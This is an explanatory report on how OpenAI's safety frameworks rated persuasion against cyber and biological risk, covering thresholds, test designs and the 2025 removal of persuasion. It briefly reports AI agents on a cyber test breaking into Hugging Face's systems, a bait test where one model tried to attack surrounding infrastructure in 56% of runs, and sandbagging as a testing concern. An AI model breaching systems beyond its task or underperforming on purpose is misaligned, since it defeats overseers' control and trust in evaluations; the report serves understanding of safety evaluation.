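# How frontier AI developers' safety frameworks have rated persuasion against cyber and biological risk

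## What do frontier safety frameworks rate, and what follows from a rating?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable general-purpose AI models sets out which dangerous capabilities it will measure and what it will do when a model reaches a given level. The frameworks deal mainly with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Persuasion, which here means changing what people believe or do through content or conversation, has been treated less consistently. OpenAI tracked it alongside cyber and biological risk in its first framework in December 2023, then removed it in April 2025. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

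Frameworks began as voluntary promises. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess the severe risks of their frontier models, set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. By November, three companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) had published detailed frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's four examples of what these companies evaluated were help with biological weapons, cyberoffense, automated AI research, and autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running), and did not include persuasion.

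Law now covers part of this. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, and the ratings below come from that older framework.

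### From a threat model to a safeguard

A rating starts with a threat model, which describes who would do the harm, how they would do it, and what the AI would add. In one threat model from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an AI helps a person with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, and gives them more help than the tools available in 2021 could.

Testers use the threat model to decide what to measure. OpenAI's biology evaluations cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. They also check whether the model can operate tools itself, for instance to order materials online. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, rather than the product customers see, and give it the best supporting software they can find, because they want to know what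 a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better technique.

A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which safeguards become compulsory, whatever users intend. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts, can then confirm or correct the test results. The findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether they are good enough. The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a committee of the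 board.

A rating is therefore a judgement informed by test scores, and sometimes a cautious one. OpenAI explains in the Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

### Capability, propensity and harm

Capability is what a model can do when a skilled person tries hard to elicit it. Propensity is how likely the model is to do it in actual use, whether asked to or not. Harm is what happens to people as a result, and it depends on much besides the model, including how many people try to cause it, how well their targets defend themselves, and whether other tools would have worked just as well.

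OpenAI's thresholds describe capability, so a model can receive a higher rating than its predecessor even if it is less prone to misbehave in tests. This happened with Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and rated higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. OpenAI also tested whether each model would attack the security infrastructure around a task instead of doing the task. In an earlier incident, AI agents taking the cyber test ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that test and planted bait in the surrounding infrastructure. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the bait in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

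Propensity can distort measurements of capability, though, because a model disposed to underperform deliberately in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, will look weaker than it is. OpenAI lists sandbagging as an area for further research. For now, its approach is either to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

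Persuasion is awkward to rate because of the gap between capability and harm. An experiment can measure whether a model's arguments change readers' minds, which is a capability. No test before release can show whether anyone will then use the model to try to swing an election, or whether they will succeed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) did not separate capability from harm very strictly. It used "risk" levels but defined them mostly by what a model could do. Its sample scorecard (the table of ratings by category) then listed, as evidence on persuasion, the share of users using the model for political persuasion and the absence of any known election campaign that relied on it. Both depend on how people use the model, so they could change even if the model did not.

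OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 version set a similar economic threshold but referred to "many individuals" instead of thousands of people. OpenAI says it set the threshold high deliberately, to give the worst risks the attention they deserve, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. A risk's exclusion from the framework therefore does not mean that OpenAI considers it harmless.

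The company uses a much lower bar where the law requires one. Its Frontier Governance Framework defines systemic risk to include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. It also lists harmful manipulation as a risk category, but it doesn't set capability tiers for it as it does for cyber and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats.

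### What each OpenAI rating triggers

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated each tracked category (a capability area it had committed to measure and guard against) as low, medium, high or critical. It gave each category a pre-mitigation rating, for the model without safeguards and specially tuned for the misuse in question, and a post-mitigation rating, for the model with safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation rating was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. A pre-mitigation rating of high in any category also required OpenAI to tighten security, so that nobody could steal the model and run it without its safeguards.

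OpenAI illustrated its rules with a hypothetical case about persuasion. In it, the company finishes training a model and rates its persuasion risk high before mitigation. It withholds the model until safeguards lower the rating to medium, and it protects the model against theft by foreign disinformation groups. OpenAI then releases the model after an outside auditor checks the result, if the company can find a qualified one.

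A medium rating required none of this. In its first published scorecards, OpenAI rated persuasion as medium, which gave the public some information about the model but did not prevent its release.

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they were "not operationally involved" in its work, and kept two capability thresholds, High and Critical. High covers abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical covers abilities that open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

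| Rating | What it triggered under the 2023 framework | What it triggers under the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing; OpenAI could deploy | No longer in use |
| Medium | Nothing; OpenAI could deploy | No longer in use |
| High | Before mitigation: tighter security. After mitigation: no deployment, but development could go on | Security controls during development, and safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before deployment |
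| Critical | After mitigation: no further development, except work that improves safety | Safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans a release; a halt to development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard |

OpenAI's "high" ratings from 2024 and "High" ratings from 2026 are not directly comparable, because the 2025 version of its framework changed how safeguards affect a rating. Under the 2023 version, safeguards could lower a model's rating. In that version's sample scorecard, persuasion falls from medium to low because mitigations make the model's writing less persuasive. Since 2025, a model that reaches High stays at High, and OpenAI separately assesses whether its safeguards are sufficient.

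This is also why a Critical rating does not amount to a ban. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. The company had also begun to monitor every use of Astra with tools, and it estimated that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run a model. Some of the slowdown was a response to the Hugging Face break-in rather than to the rating. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and put the model on general release two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the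 most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

How firmly the 2025 rules bind OpenAI is open to dispute. AI Lab Watch's blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible than the old one but criticizes the passages on safeguards for setting no level of assurance, which leaves the document "not much of a commitment" in substance. In August 2026 a rating did stop work that OpenAI wanted to do, which partly answers this criticism. But the company still decides what "sufficiently minimize" means, and it has kept the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the competitor's release, and it must announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

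### A threshold and a usage policy

Since April 2025, OpenAI has relied on usage policies and investigations of misuse to deal with persuasion. A usage policy sets rules on what customers may do with a model, and the developer enforces it through refusals, monitoring and account bans.

Suppose a model can write scam messages that persuade strangers to send money. A developer with a capability threshold for this would test for the ability before release, using a version of the model that does not refuse. If the messages succeed often enough to cross the threshold, the developer must put safeguards in place before any customer uses the model and satisfy its own reviewers that the safeguards work, even if nobody has sent a scam yet. A developer with only a usage policy forbids scams, trains the model to refuse obvious requests, monitors traffic and closes the accounts of people it catches. That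 policy is the same however well the model writes scams, and it does not require the developer to test for this ability.

In practice, usage policies and capability thresholds overlap. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) listed usage policies, monitoring and enforcement among the mitigations it applies when it deploys a model. Crossing a threshold may well lead a developer to adopt a usage policy, but the developer has to measure the ability first and then show that the policy is enough. It also has to set the threshold low enough to cover the misuse in question. In 2023 OpenAI rated help with typical scams and spear phishing (deceptive messages written for one particular target) as medium persuasion risk, a level at which it could still release the model, so the old framework might not have required any extra safeguards against the scam writer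 in the example.

Measurement also supports inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm in question. Such an argument does not depend on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour, but it fails once the model acquires those capabilities. OpenAI still relied on this argument in April 2025, when it wrote that its models' own limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. The argument stopped applying to cyber in February 2026, when OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in that category. From then on, its case for release had to rest on the safeguards.

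## Why did OpenAI rate persuasion medium before cyber and biology?

The most likely reason is that medium was easier to reach in persuasion. A model could reach it by matching ordinary human writing or conversation, whereas in cyber and biology it had to make already skilled people noticeably better at their work. GPT-4o, the first model OpenAI rated medium for persuasion, also seems to have been better at writing than at hacking, but the ratings can't establish that because OpenAI measured the two abilities differently.

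OpenAI also rated persuasion medium not long before the other two. It published its first medium rating for persuasion in August 2024, for biological threats about five weeks later, and for cyber in February 2025. All the scores below come from models of that period, so they help explain OpenAI's ratings but don't show what AI can do now.

### What medium meant in 2023

In its first framework, OpenAI described each level separately for each tracked category. Shortened, the descriptions for persuasion, cyber and CBRN were these:

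| Level | Persuasion | Cyber | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Helps attackers only with work other than programming, such as translation, and cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an attack | About as useful as textbooks and search engines |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human-written content (an op-ed from a reputable news source, say) or a conversation with a typical, randomly assigned person | Makes operators much more productive at key tasks, for example with more than a twofold saving in time | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help with making a known threat |
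| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Finds and develops high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy | Lets an expert develop a new kind of threat, or gives anyone with basic training enough help to make a threat |
| Critical | Persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | Finds and develops working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone make a known one, or completes the whole production cycle without human help |

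OpenAI compared persuasion with ordinary human work because of how much a model could produce. It said strong persuasion is rare and usually takes a lot of effort, but a model could produce persuasive content up to its own skill level at almost no cost. Using a model rated medium would therefore be like hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". On this view, average persuasion becomes a problem in large quantities, so it makes sense to start paying attention at that level.

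The CBRN levels depended on whom the model helped. At medium, it helped experts, and OpenAI considered the risk limited because they already knew the field. At high, someone who had taken an introductory undergraduate biology course could make a weapon with the model's help. The cyber levels were based first on how much time a model saved its human operators and, at high, on what it could do without them. The fourth category, model autonomy, was closer to a list of tasks. A model reached medium if it could, for instance, use off-the-shelf software to finish well-specified coding tasks in a small practice repository.

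The definitions also took existing alternatives into account for biology but not for persuasion. A model that knew a lot of biology was still rated low if a textbook or search engine would have done just as well. A model that could write a decent op-ed was rated medium, even though anyone who wanted an op-ed could already get a person to write one.

For persuasion, by contrast, the medium level began at a typical op-ed and the high level at a "country-wide change agent", a person who can move a whole country. Most of the range of human persuasive ability lies between the two and counted as medium, so a model could become much more persuasive without its rating changing. OpenAI named no example of a change agent and did not explain how to compare a model with one. It called its levels from medium to critical speculative and expected to refine them.

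### A sample scorecard with persuasion already at medium

The sample scorecard in OpenAI's first framework rated persuasion and autonomy medium and cyber and CBRN low before mitigation. OpenAI invented these ratings and often printed "X%" in place of a test result, so the sample is not evidence about any model. But it suggests that OpenAI found it natural to imagine a model reaching medium in persuasion while cyber and CBRN were still low, eight months before it published such a result.

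The tests in the sample are more revealing. The imaginary model did better than humans on two tests that measured political opinions, one after people read articles and the other after they had long conversations with a digital "friend". But it failed every test in which it had to get someone to do something. It did not increase donations to charity or persuade more people to install a browser extension, and its phishing emails did not get employees to hand over their login details. A biology laboratory approved few of its subtly dangerous research proposals. No OpenAI employee ran code in which it had hidden a backdoor, and none tried to copy a model's weights for it.

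OpenAI still rated this imaginary model medium, because a model only had to change opinions, not behaviour, to reach that level. The real tests of GPT-4o also measured opinions. The persuasion results that OpenAI later published for GPT-4o, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 do not include the phishing, laboratory or backdoor tests.

### When each category reached medium

OpenAI first rated persuasion medium in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). The table gives the ratings published from then until the end of February 2025, with the date of each card.

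| Model | Date | Persuasion | CBRN | Autonomy | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 August 2024 | Medium (borderline) | Low | Low | Low |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| o1 | December 2024 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deep research | 25 February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
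| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

OpenAI's CBRN rating reached medium with o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* reproduced the scorecard, and DailyAI's *o1 is smarter but more deceptive with a “medium” danger level* covered the ratings on 16 September 2024. Sherwood News' *But how risky are OpenAI's new models, really?* reported OpenAI's finding that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and quoted the company's view that people without expertise would still lack the necessary laboratory skills. The blog post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* attributed the higher rating to a test in which o1-preview was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning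 an attack, while GPT-4o and older models were not.

OpenAI's later *o3-mini System Card* (2025) confirms that o1 was rated medium overall. Among the measures introduced with the o-series, it lists extra monitoring of CBRN and persuasion, "given their Medium risk levels". It also describes o3-mini as the first model to reach medium for autonomy. o3-mini reached that level because it did well on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test in which models fix real problems in public software projects.

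Cyber was the last of the three to be rated medium. OpenAI first gave it that rating in the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), for deep research, a model that searches the web and writes long reports. The model sometimes found the answers to its hacking tests online, so OpenAI had to be careful with the scores. Given twelve attempts at each professional-level task, the model solved 70% of the tasks with web access and 47% without. When OpenAI excluded the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions, web access no longer made a significant difference. The score without web access was enough on its own for a medium rating.

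So persuasion was the only category at medium for about five weeks. Autonomy reached medium just under six months after persuasion, and cyber after six and a half. Even these gaps are partly due to OpenAI's release schedule, since it published ratings when it launched products and had already released GPT-4o's text features before the card came out. The ratings also did not rise steadily. Persuasion was medium on every card, but OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), published two days after deep research's, rated cyber and autonomy low again. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest language model but not a reasoning model, and it did worse than deep research on most of the technical tests.

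Mitigation changed the ratings less than the sample scorecard had suggested. OpenAI gave o3-mini the same ratings before and after mitigation, "to err on the side of caution". The released version reliably refused to answer the long-form questions about making a biological threat, but OpenAI still rated its biological risk medium.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness on people, in one study of text and another of voice. It fixed the thresholds for each rating in advance.

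In the text study, participants read articles written by GPT-4o or talked to a GPT-4o chatbot about political topics, including abortion, the minimum wage and immigration. OpenAI compared how much this changed their opinions with how much articles by professional writers did. Overall, the AI was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI concluded that the persuasion risk from text had "marginally" crossed from low into medium.

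Three out of twelve is hard to interpret because the persuasion section of the card does not specify whether the AI's advantage had to be statistically significant or whether a higher average was enough. If a higher average was enough, three is a poor result, since two equally persuasive sides would have split the comparisons about evenly. If the difference had to be significant, three is more than one would expect from chance. This may not matter much for the rating, because medium only required GPT-4o to be comparable with typical human writing. Professional articles are a fairly demanding version of that standard, so a rough tie with them would qualify.

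The voice study had over 3,800 participants, all in US states where the Senate race was not close. They heard an audio clip of GPT-4o or a person, or had a conversation with one of them. OpenAI measured the effect on their hypothetical party preferences and asked them again a week later.

| What participants heard | Effect straight away | Effect a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
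| Conversation with a person | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Audio clip by GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Audio clip by a person | 7.82% | 1.19% |

GPT-4o's conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones on people's opinions, and its audio clips had 78%. OpenAI rated voice low on this basis, which gives some idea of how close the effects had to be to count as "comparable". After a week, human conversations had lost about four fifths of their effect and GPT-4o's had lost slightly more. GPT-4o's clips had a small negative effect by then, which could well be noise. OpenAI introduced the follow-up for the voice study, so the medium rating for text rests on people's opinions immediately after the persuasion attempt.

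The Safety Advisory Group recommended a pre-mitigation rating of "borderline medium" for GPT-4o's persuasion risk. Under the 2023 rules, a model's overall rating was its highest category rating, so this made GPT-4o a medium-risk model.

GPT-4o's hacking results in the same card were poor. OpenAI tested it on 172 capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition exercises where the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The model had standard hacking tools, up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt, and ten attempts at each task. It solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the collegiate tasks and 1% of the professional ones. OpenAI noted that it often started with a sensible strategy but did not switch when that strategy failed. It also sometimes filled its working memory by printing large files.

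For biology, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about making a biological threat with help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. The company judged that the model fell short of medium risk, although GPT-4o scored 69% on a separate set of questions about laboratory know-how and troubleshooting when its most common answer out of ten attempts was counted.

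### ChangeMyView, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay

From the o1 models onwards, OpenAI relied on different persuasion tests. They were easier to repeat for each new model, but they measured less directly whether people changed their minds.

ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI collected posts from the forum along with persuasive replies by humans, and had its models write replies too. Human evaluators read a post with one of the replies and scored how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 such evaluations to calculate the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one, with 50% meaning that the two were evenly matched.

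GPT-4o and the first o1 models scored between 70% and 80%, Sherwood News reported. By January 2025, o1, o3-mini and the latest version of GPT-4o all scored between 80% and 90%, as did deep research a month later. OpenAI called this human-level persuasion and reserved "clear superhuman performance" for scores well above 95%. "Human-level" is an odd label for a model whose replies beat human ones about four times out of five, although it fits the 2023 definitions, where the next level up was someone who could sway a country. The bigger problem is that the evaluators, who were not the people who held the opinion, judged how persuasive a reply seemed. OpenAI did not measure whether the reply changed anyone's mind.

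OpenAI also had people compare short political messages by different models and pick the more persuasive one. o1 beat GPT-4o only 53.3% of the time, and GPT-4o beat o3-mini.

The other two tests had no human participants. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has been told that it just received $100 and should use it rationally. OpenAI ran this conversation 1,000 times for each model. In MakeMeSay, a manipulator model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate" or "exhausted", without using the word first. At the end, GPT-4o is told that this was a game, and the manipulator loses if GPT-4o correctly guesses the codeword.

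Scores on these games varied widely between models. Sherwood News reported that in the first o1 results, the model playing the con artist got paid about 25% of the time before mitigation and 11% after. The version of o3-mini without safety training got paid 79% of the time, deep research 36% and GPT-4.5 57%. GPT-4.5 often asked for just two or three dollars, so deep research took in more money overall. In MakeMeSay, GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games and deep research only 24%, which was worse than GPT-4o's score.

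Some of this variation came from whether the models would play the part. Mitigation cut o1's success at MakeMePay by more than half, although it presumably did not make the model worse at arguing. A model's success at fooling GPT-4o is also at best indirect evidence that it can fool people. OpenAI labelled both games "contextual", which seems to mean that they were background to the rating and did not decide it. Yet they were the only persuasion tests OpenAI reported for GPT-4.5, which it still rated medium.

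OpenAI's medium rating for deep research is also strange. OpenAI had set the medium level where it did because models could make persuasive content at almost no cost, but deep research was slow and expensive to run, and OpenAI itself called it "ill-suited to scaled persuasion campaigns". In the same passage, it said it was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion also depends on how people personalise, distribute and repeat the content.

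### What the order of the ratings shows

OpenAI may have rated persuasion medium before cyber and biology because it had set a lower threshold for medium in persuasion, because its persuasion tests were easier to pass, or because GPT-4o was better at persuading people than at hacking or biology. All three could be true.

The best-supported explanation is that the bar for persuasion was lower. OpenAI rated persuasion against a typical person picked at random. If it had rated hacking the same way, a model that could solve 19% of high-school hacking challenges would probably have been rated medium straight away, because most people have never broken into a computer system. Biology might also have been rated medium. OpenAI later tested several models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Humans averaged 40%, and the improvements over GPT-4o that OpenAI reported imply that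 GPT-4o had scored about 41%.

The later ratings also point to a lower bar. In tests for the o3-mini card, biologists with PhDs compared the model's answers to questions about biological threats with some of the best answers that human experts had written. The version of o3-mini without safety training came out ahead on accuracy, clarity and ease of carrying out in a laboratory. OpenAI rated it medium for CBRN, the same level GPT-4o had reached in persuasion by roughly matching professional writers. Cyber was stricter still:

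| Model | High-school tasks solved | Collegiate | Professional | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (10 attempts) | 19% | 0% | 1% | Low |
| o3-mini (12 attempts) | 61% | 21% | 21% | Low |
| GPT-4.5 (12 attempts) | 53% | 16% | 2% | Low |
| Deep research without web access (12 attempts) | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |

OpenAI changed the set of tasks between system cards, so small differences in scores mean little. But o3-mini could solve a fifth of the professional challenges, far more than a typical person could, and OpenAI still rated its cyber risk low.

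It is less clear whether the persuasion tests were also easier. They suited a language model because GPT-4o only had to write an article or hold a conversation, and a weak paragraph would not ruin the result. In a hacking challenge, one wrong step can mean failure. Technical scores also depend heavily on the tools a model gets. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 39% of the SWE-bench tasks with one set of supporting software and 61% with another, though the two versions of the model differed slightly. GPT-4o might have done better at hacking with better tools, but it needed none to write an article.

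The hacking tests also did not match the definition of medium cyber, which was about how much time a model saved a human operator. In the capture-the-flag tests the model worked alone, and a model that fails to finish a challenge might still save an expert hours. OpenAI acknowledged a different weakness: the challenges are much simpler than real attacks, because the player knows there is a vulnerability and gets a hint about where to start. The first problem could make a cyber rating too low and the second could make it too high, so it's hard to know which way the tests were biased overall.

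The persuasion tests were demanding in some respects. OpenAI compared GPT-4o with professionals, a higher standard than the typical human writing mentioned in the definition. The voice study was a reasonable test of conversation with real people, and GPT-4o did not reach medium in it. The format mattered a great deal, since the same model got different persuasion ratings for text and voice.

The idea that GPT-4o's social skills were ahead of its technical ones also has some merit. Compared with professionals in each field, it did about as well at writing political articles but solved almost none of the hacking tasks. It might even have met the standard OpenAI used for cyber if that standard had been applied to persuasion. A model that can quickly produce an article about as persuasive as a professional's would very likely save a campaign writer more than half the time spent on a draft, although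 OpenAI did not measure this and drafting is only part of a campaign. The voice results narrow the claim to persuasive writing. In live conversation, arguably the more social skill, GPT-4o had about two thirds of the effect of another person.

The fact that persuasion reached medium before biology shows very little. The two ratings came five weeks apart, and the model rated medium for biology was of a new kind. On the questions about laboratory know-how, GPT-4o scored 69% in August and o3-mini scored 68% in January, yet OpenAI rated GPT-4o low and o3-mini medium. The two models differed more in their long answers about how to make a biological threat. By February, biology was closer than persuasion to a high rating. OpenAI considered its models "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, which would have raised their rating to high.

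Over the same months, the share of professional hacking tasks that models completed rose from 1% to 47%, while persuasion scores moved much less. Training models to reason seems to have helped far more with technical problems than with political messages. Perhaps models had learned to persuade early, from ordinary text, and only later learned to hack. But the scores would look much the same if the persuasion tests could no longer register an improvement. Measuring how much time each model saved professional persuaders and hackers would have put the two skills on a common scale, but OpenAI's persuasion tests in this period did not measure time saved.

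## Why did OpenAI remove persuasion in April 2025?

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the risks did not meet the criteria it had just introduced for deciding which capabilities to track. It did not explain which criterion they failed. The removal ended the company's commitment to keep measuring persuasion and to hold back a model that rated high. It did not lift any existing restriction, since OpenAI had never published a persuasion rating above medium.

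OpenAI announced the change on 15 April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), just under seven weeks after it rated GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion.

### The five criteria

In 2023, OpenAI chose its tracked categories by looking for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. Persuasion could qualify as one step in a larger disaster. Under the stricter 2025 framework, a capability must create a risk that meets all five criteria below. The examples come from OpenAI's descriptions of biological risk, but OpenAI did not itself match them to the criteria.

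| Criterion | What it requires | Example from biology |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a chain of causes from frontier AI to severe harm | A model helps a person with basic training make a known biological weapon |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Questions about each stage of making a weapon, from the idea to its release |
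| Severe | The harm could reach the framework's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A dangerous new agent could kill millions |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, say) could not produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or in those hands | A novice gets more help than the tools of 2021 could give |
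| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once it is under way | An agent spreads easily and society has few defences against it |

OpenAI says that Meta's safety framework partly informed these criteria. The criteria leave out a lot besides persuasion. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a critique of the revision, points out that OpenAI also does not ask for tests of whether a model can help develop lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

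### OpenAI's reasons

The new framework has one paragraph on persuasion, and most of it describes what OpenAI was already doing about the problem elsewhere. OpenAI then gives two reasons for the removal: many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" in a framework that deals only with severe harm.

The point about society does not distinguish persuasion from the risks OpenAI kept. In the same framework, OpenAI says it should contribute to better cyberdefence policies if a model reaches High cyber ability, and to pandemic preparedness if a model reaches Critical biological ability. Two months earlier, in the deep research system card, it had called for stronger physical security around materials that people could use to make biological weapons. OpenAI evidently thinks society has to help with these risks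 too, yet it still measures them and sets thresholds for them.

OpenAI's criteria for tracked categories don't settle why it removed persuasion, because it published no reasoning on how it applied each one to persuasion. It did give some reasoning for other decisions. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category because the risk was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and it moved nuclear risk out of the tracked categories partly because much of the necessary information is classified.

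OpenAI's wording suggests that persuasion may have failed the severity criterion, since it refers to the framework's definition of severe harm. The argument about society suggests that OpenAI considered the harm remediable. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that remediability was the only technical ground he could find for the exclusion.

The third possible explanation is that persuasion is hard to measure. In February 2025, when OpenAI said it was reconsidering how it assessed persuasion, it noted that the real influence operations it had caught often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. A test in which someone reads a single argument cannot capture either. But difficulty of measurement alone would not explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion altogether, because it had just created Research Categories partly for capabilities it could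 not yet measure rigorously.

OpenAI's main reason for removing persuasion affects what could lead the company to restore it. If OpenAI thought persuasion was too hard to measure, better tests could be enough. If it thought the harm was not severe enough, it would need evidence of greater harm. If it thinks society can always repair the damage, models could become far more persuasive without affecting its decision. People outside the company cannot tell what evidence would change that decision.

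OpenAI also did not explain why its view of the stakes had changed. In 2023 it wrote that persuasion at the high level could dramatically affect elections, and that at the critical level it would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Its 2023 definition of catastrophic harm was close to its 2025 definition of severe harm, so a stricter definition can't explain much of the change. The main reason must be the other criteria or a different judgement about what persuasive AI could do.

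### Where the parts of the category went

The old category covered more than political messages. In 2023, OpenAI put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access) under persuasion as well. In 2025 these parts went to different places:

| Part of the old category | Where OpenAI dealt with it from April 2025 | What that covers |
|---|---|---|
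| Political persuasion | The Model Spec, usage policies and misuse investigations, all outside the framework | Manipulation of political views, campaigning and lobbying, and influence operations |
| Social engineering | Long-range Autonomy, a Research Category | Tricking people as a step in a long operation, such as a cyberattack, that a model carries out without human direction |
| Deception | Undermining Safeguards, a Research Category | Deception that a model uses to get around the safeguards placed on it |

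The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI also promised to keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. For society-level solutions, it pointed to its work on content provenance, which means recording where media comes from. It sat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops technical standards for provenance, and supported state legislation in Florida and California.

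The two Research Categories cover only a small part of what the old persuasion category covered. Both are mainly about what a model might do by itself. Neither covers a criminal's use of a model to write convincing scams, although the old category covered scams. They also don't cover a model that deceives voters on a client's behalf, because that deception isn't aimed at OpenAI's safeguards.

OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category. Doing so would have committed the company to developing threat models for persuasion, working on better tests, and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group would also have received periodic reviews and considered whether the framework needed to change in response.

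OpenAI did make nuclear and radiological risk a Research Category, even though it said that nobody could fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It had also found, using unclassified information, that deep research could not meaningfully help anyone build such weapons. So a risk could be a Research Category even if it was hard to measure and current models lacked the relevant ability.

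OpenAI describes these categories as covering capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. A nuclear weapon clearly could, but by leaving persuasion out, OpenAI implied that persuasion could not, at least by the framework's definition of severe harm. This is some further evidence that OpenAI removed persuasion mainly because it judged the potential harm not severe enough, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

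### What the removal changed in practice

Removing persuasion did not make any existing model easier to release, because a medium rating had never prevented deployment. The 2023 rules also did not require the extra monitoring that OpenAI had introduced with its o-series models, and OpenAI said in April that it would continue to monitor misuse, though outside the framework.

Persuasion appeared to hold back a product in only one case. OpenAI's paper on deep research seemed to link its work on persuasion to its decision about whether to offer the model through its API, which lets other companies build on its models. According to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*, OpenAI then said that it had worded the paper incorrectly and that the persuasion work was separate from the API decision.

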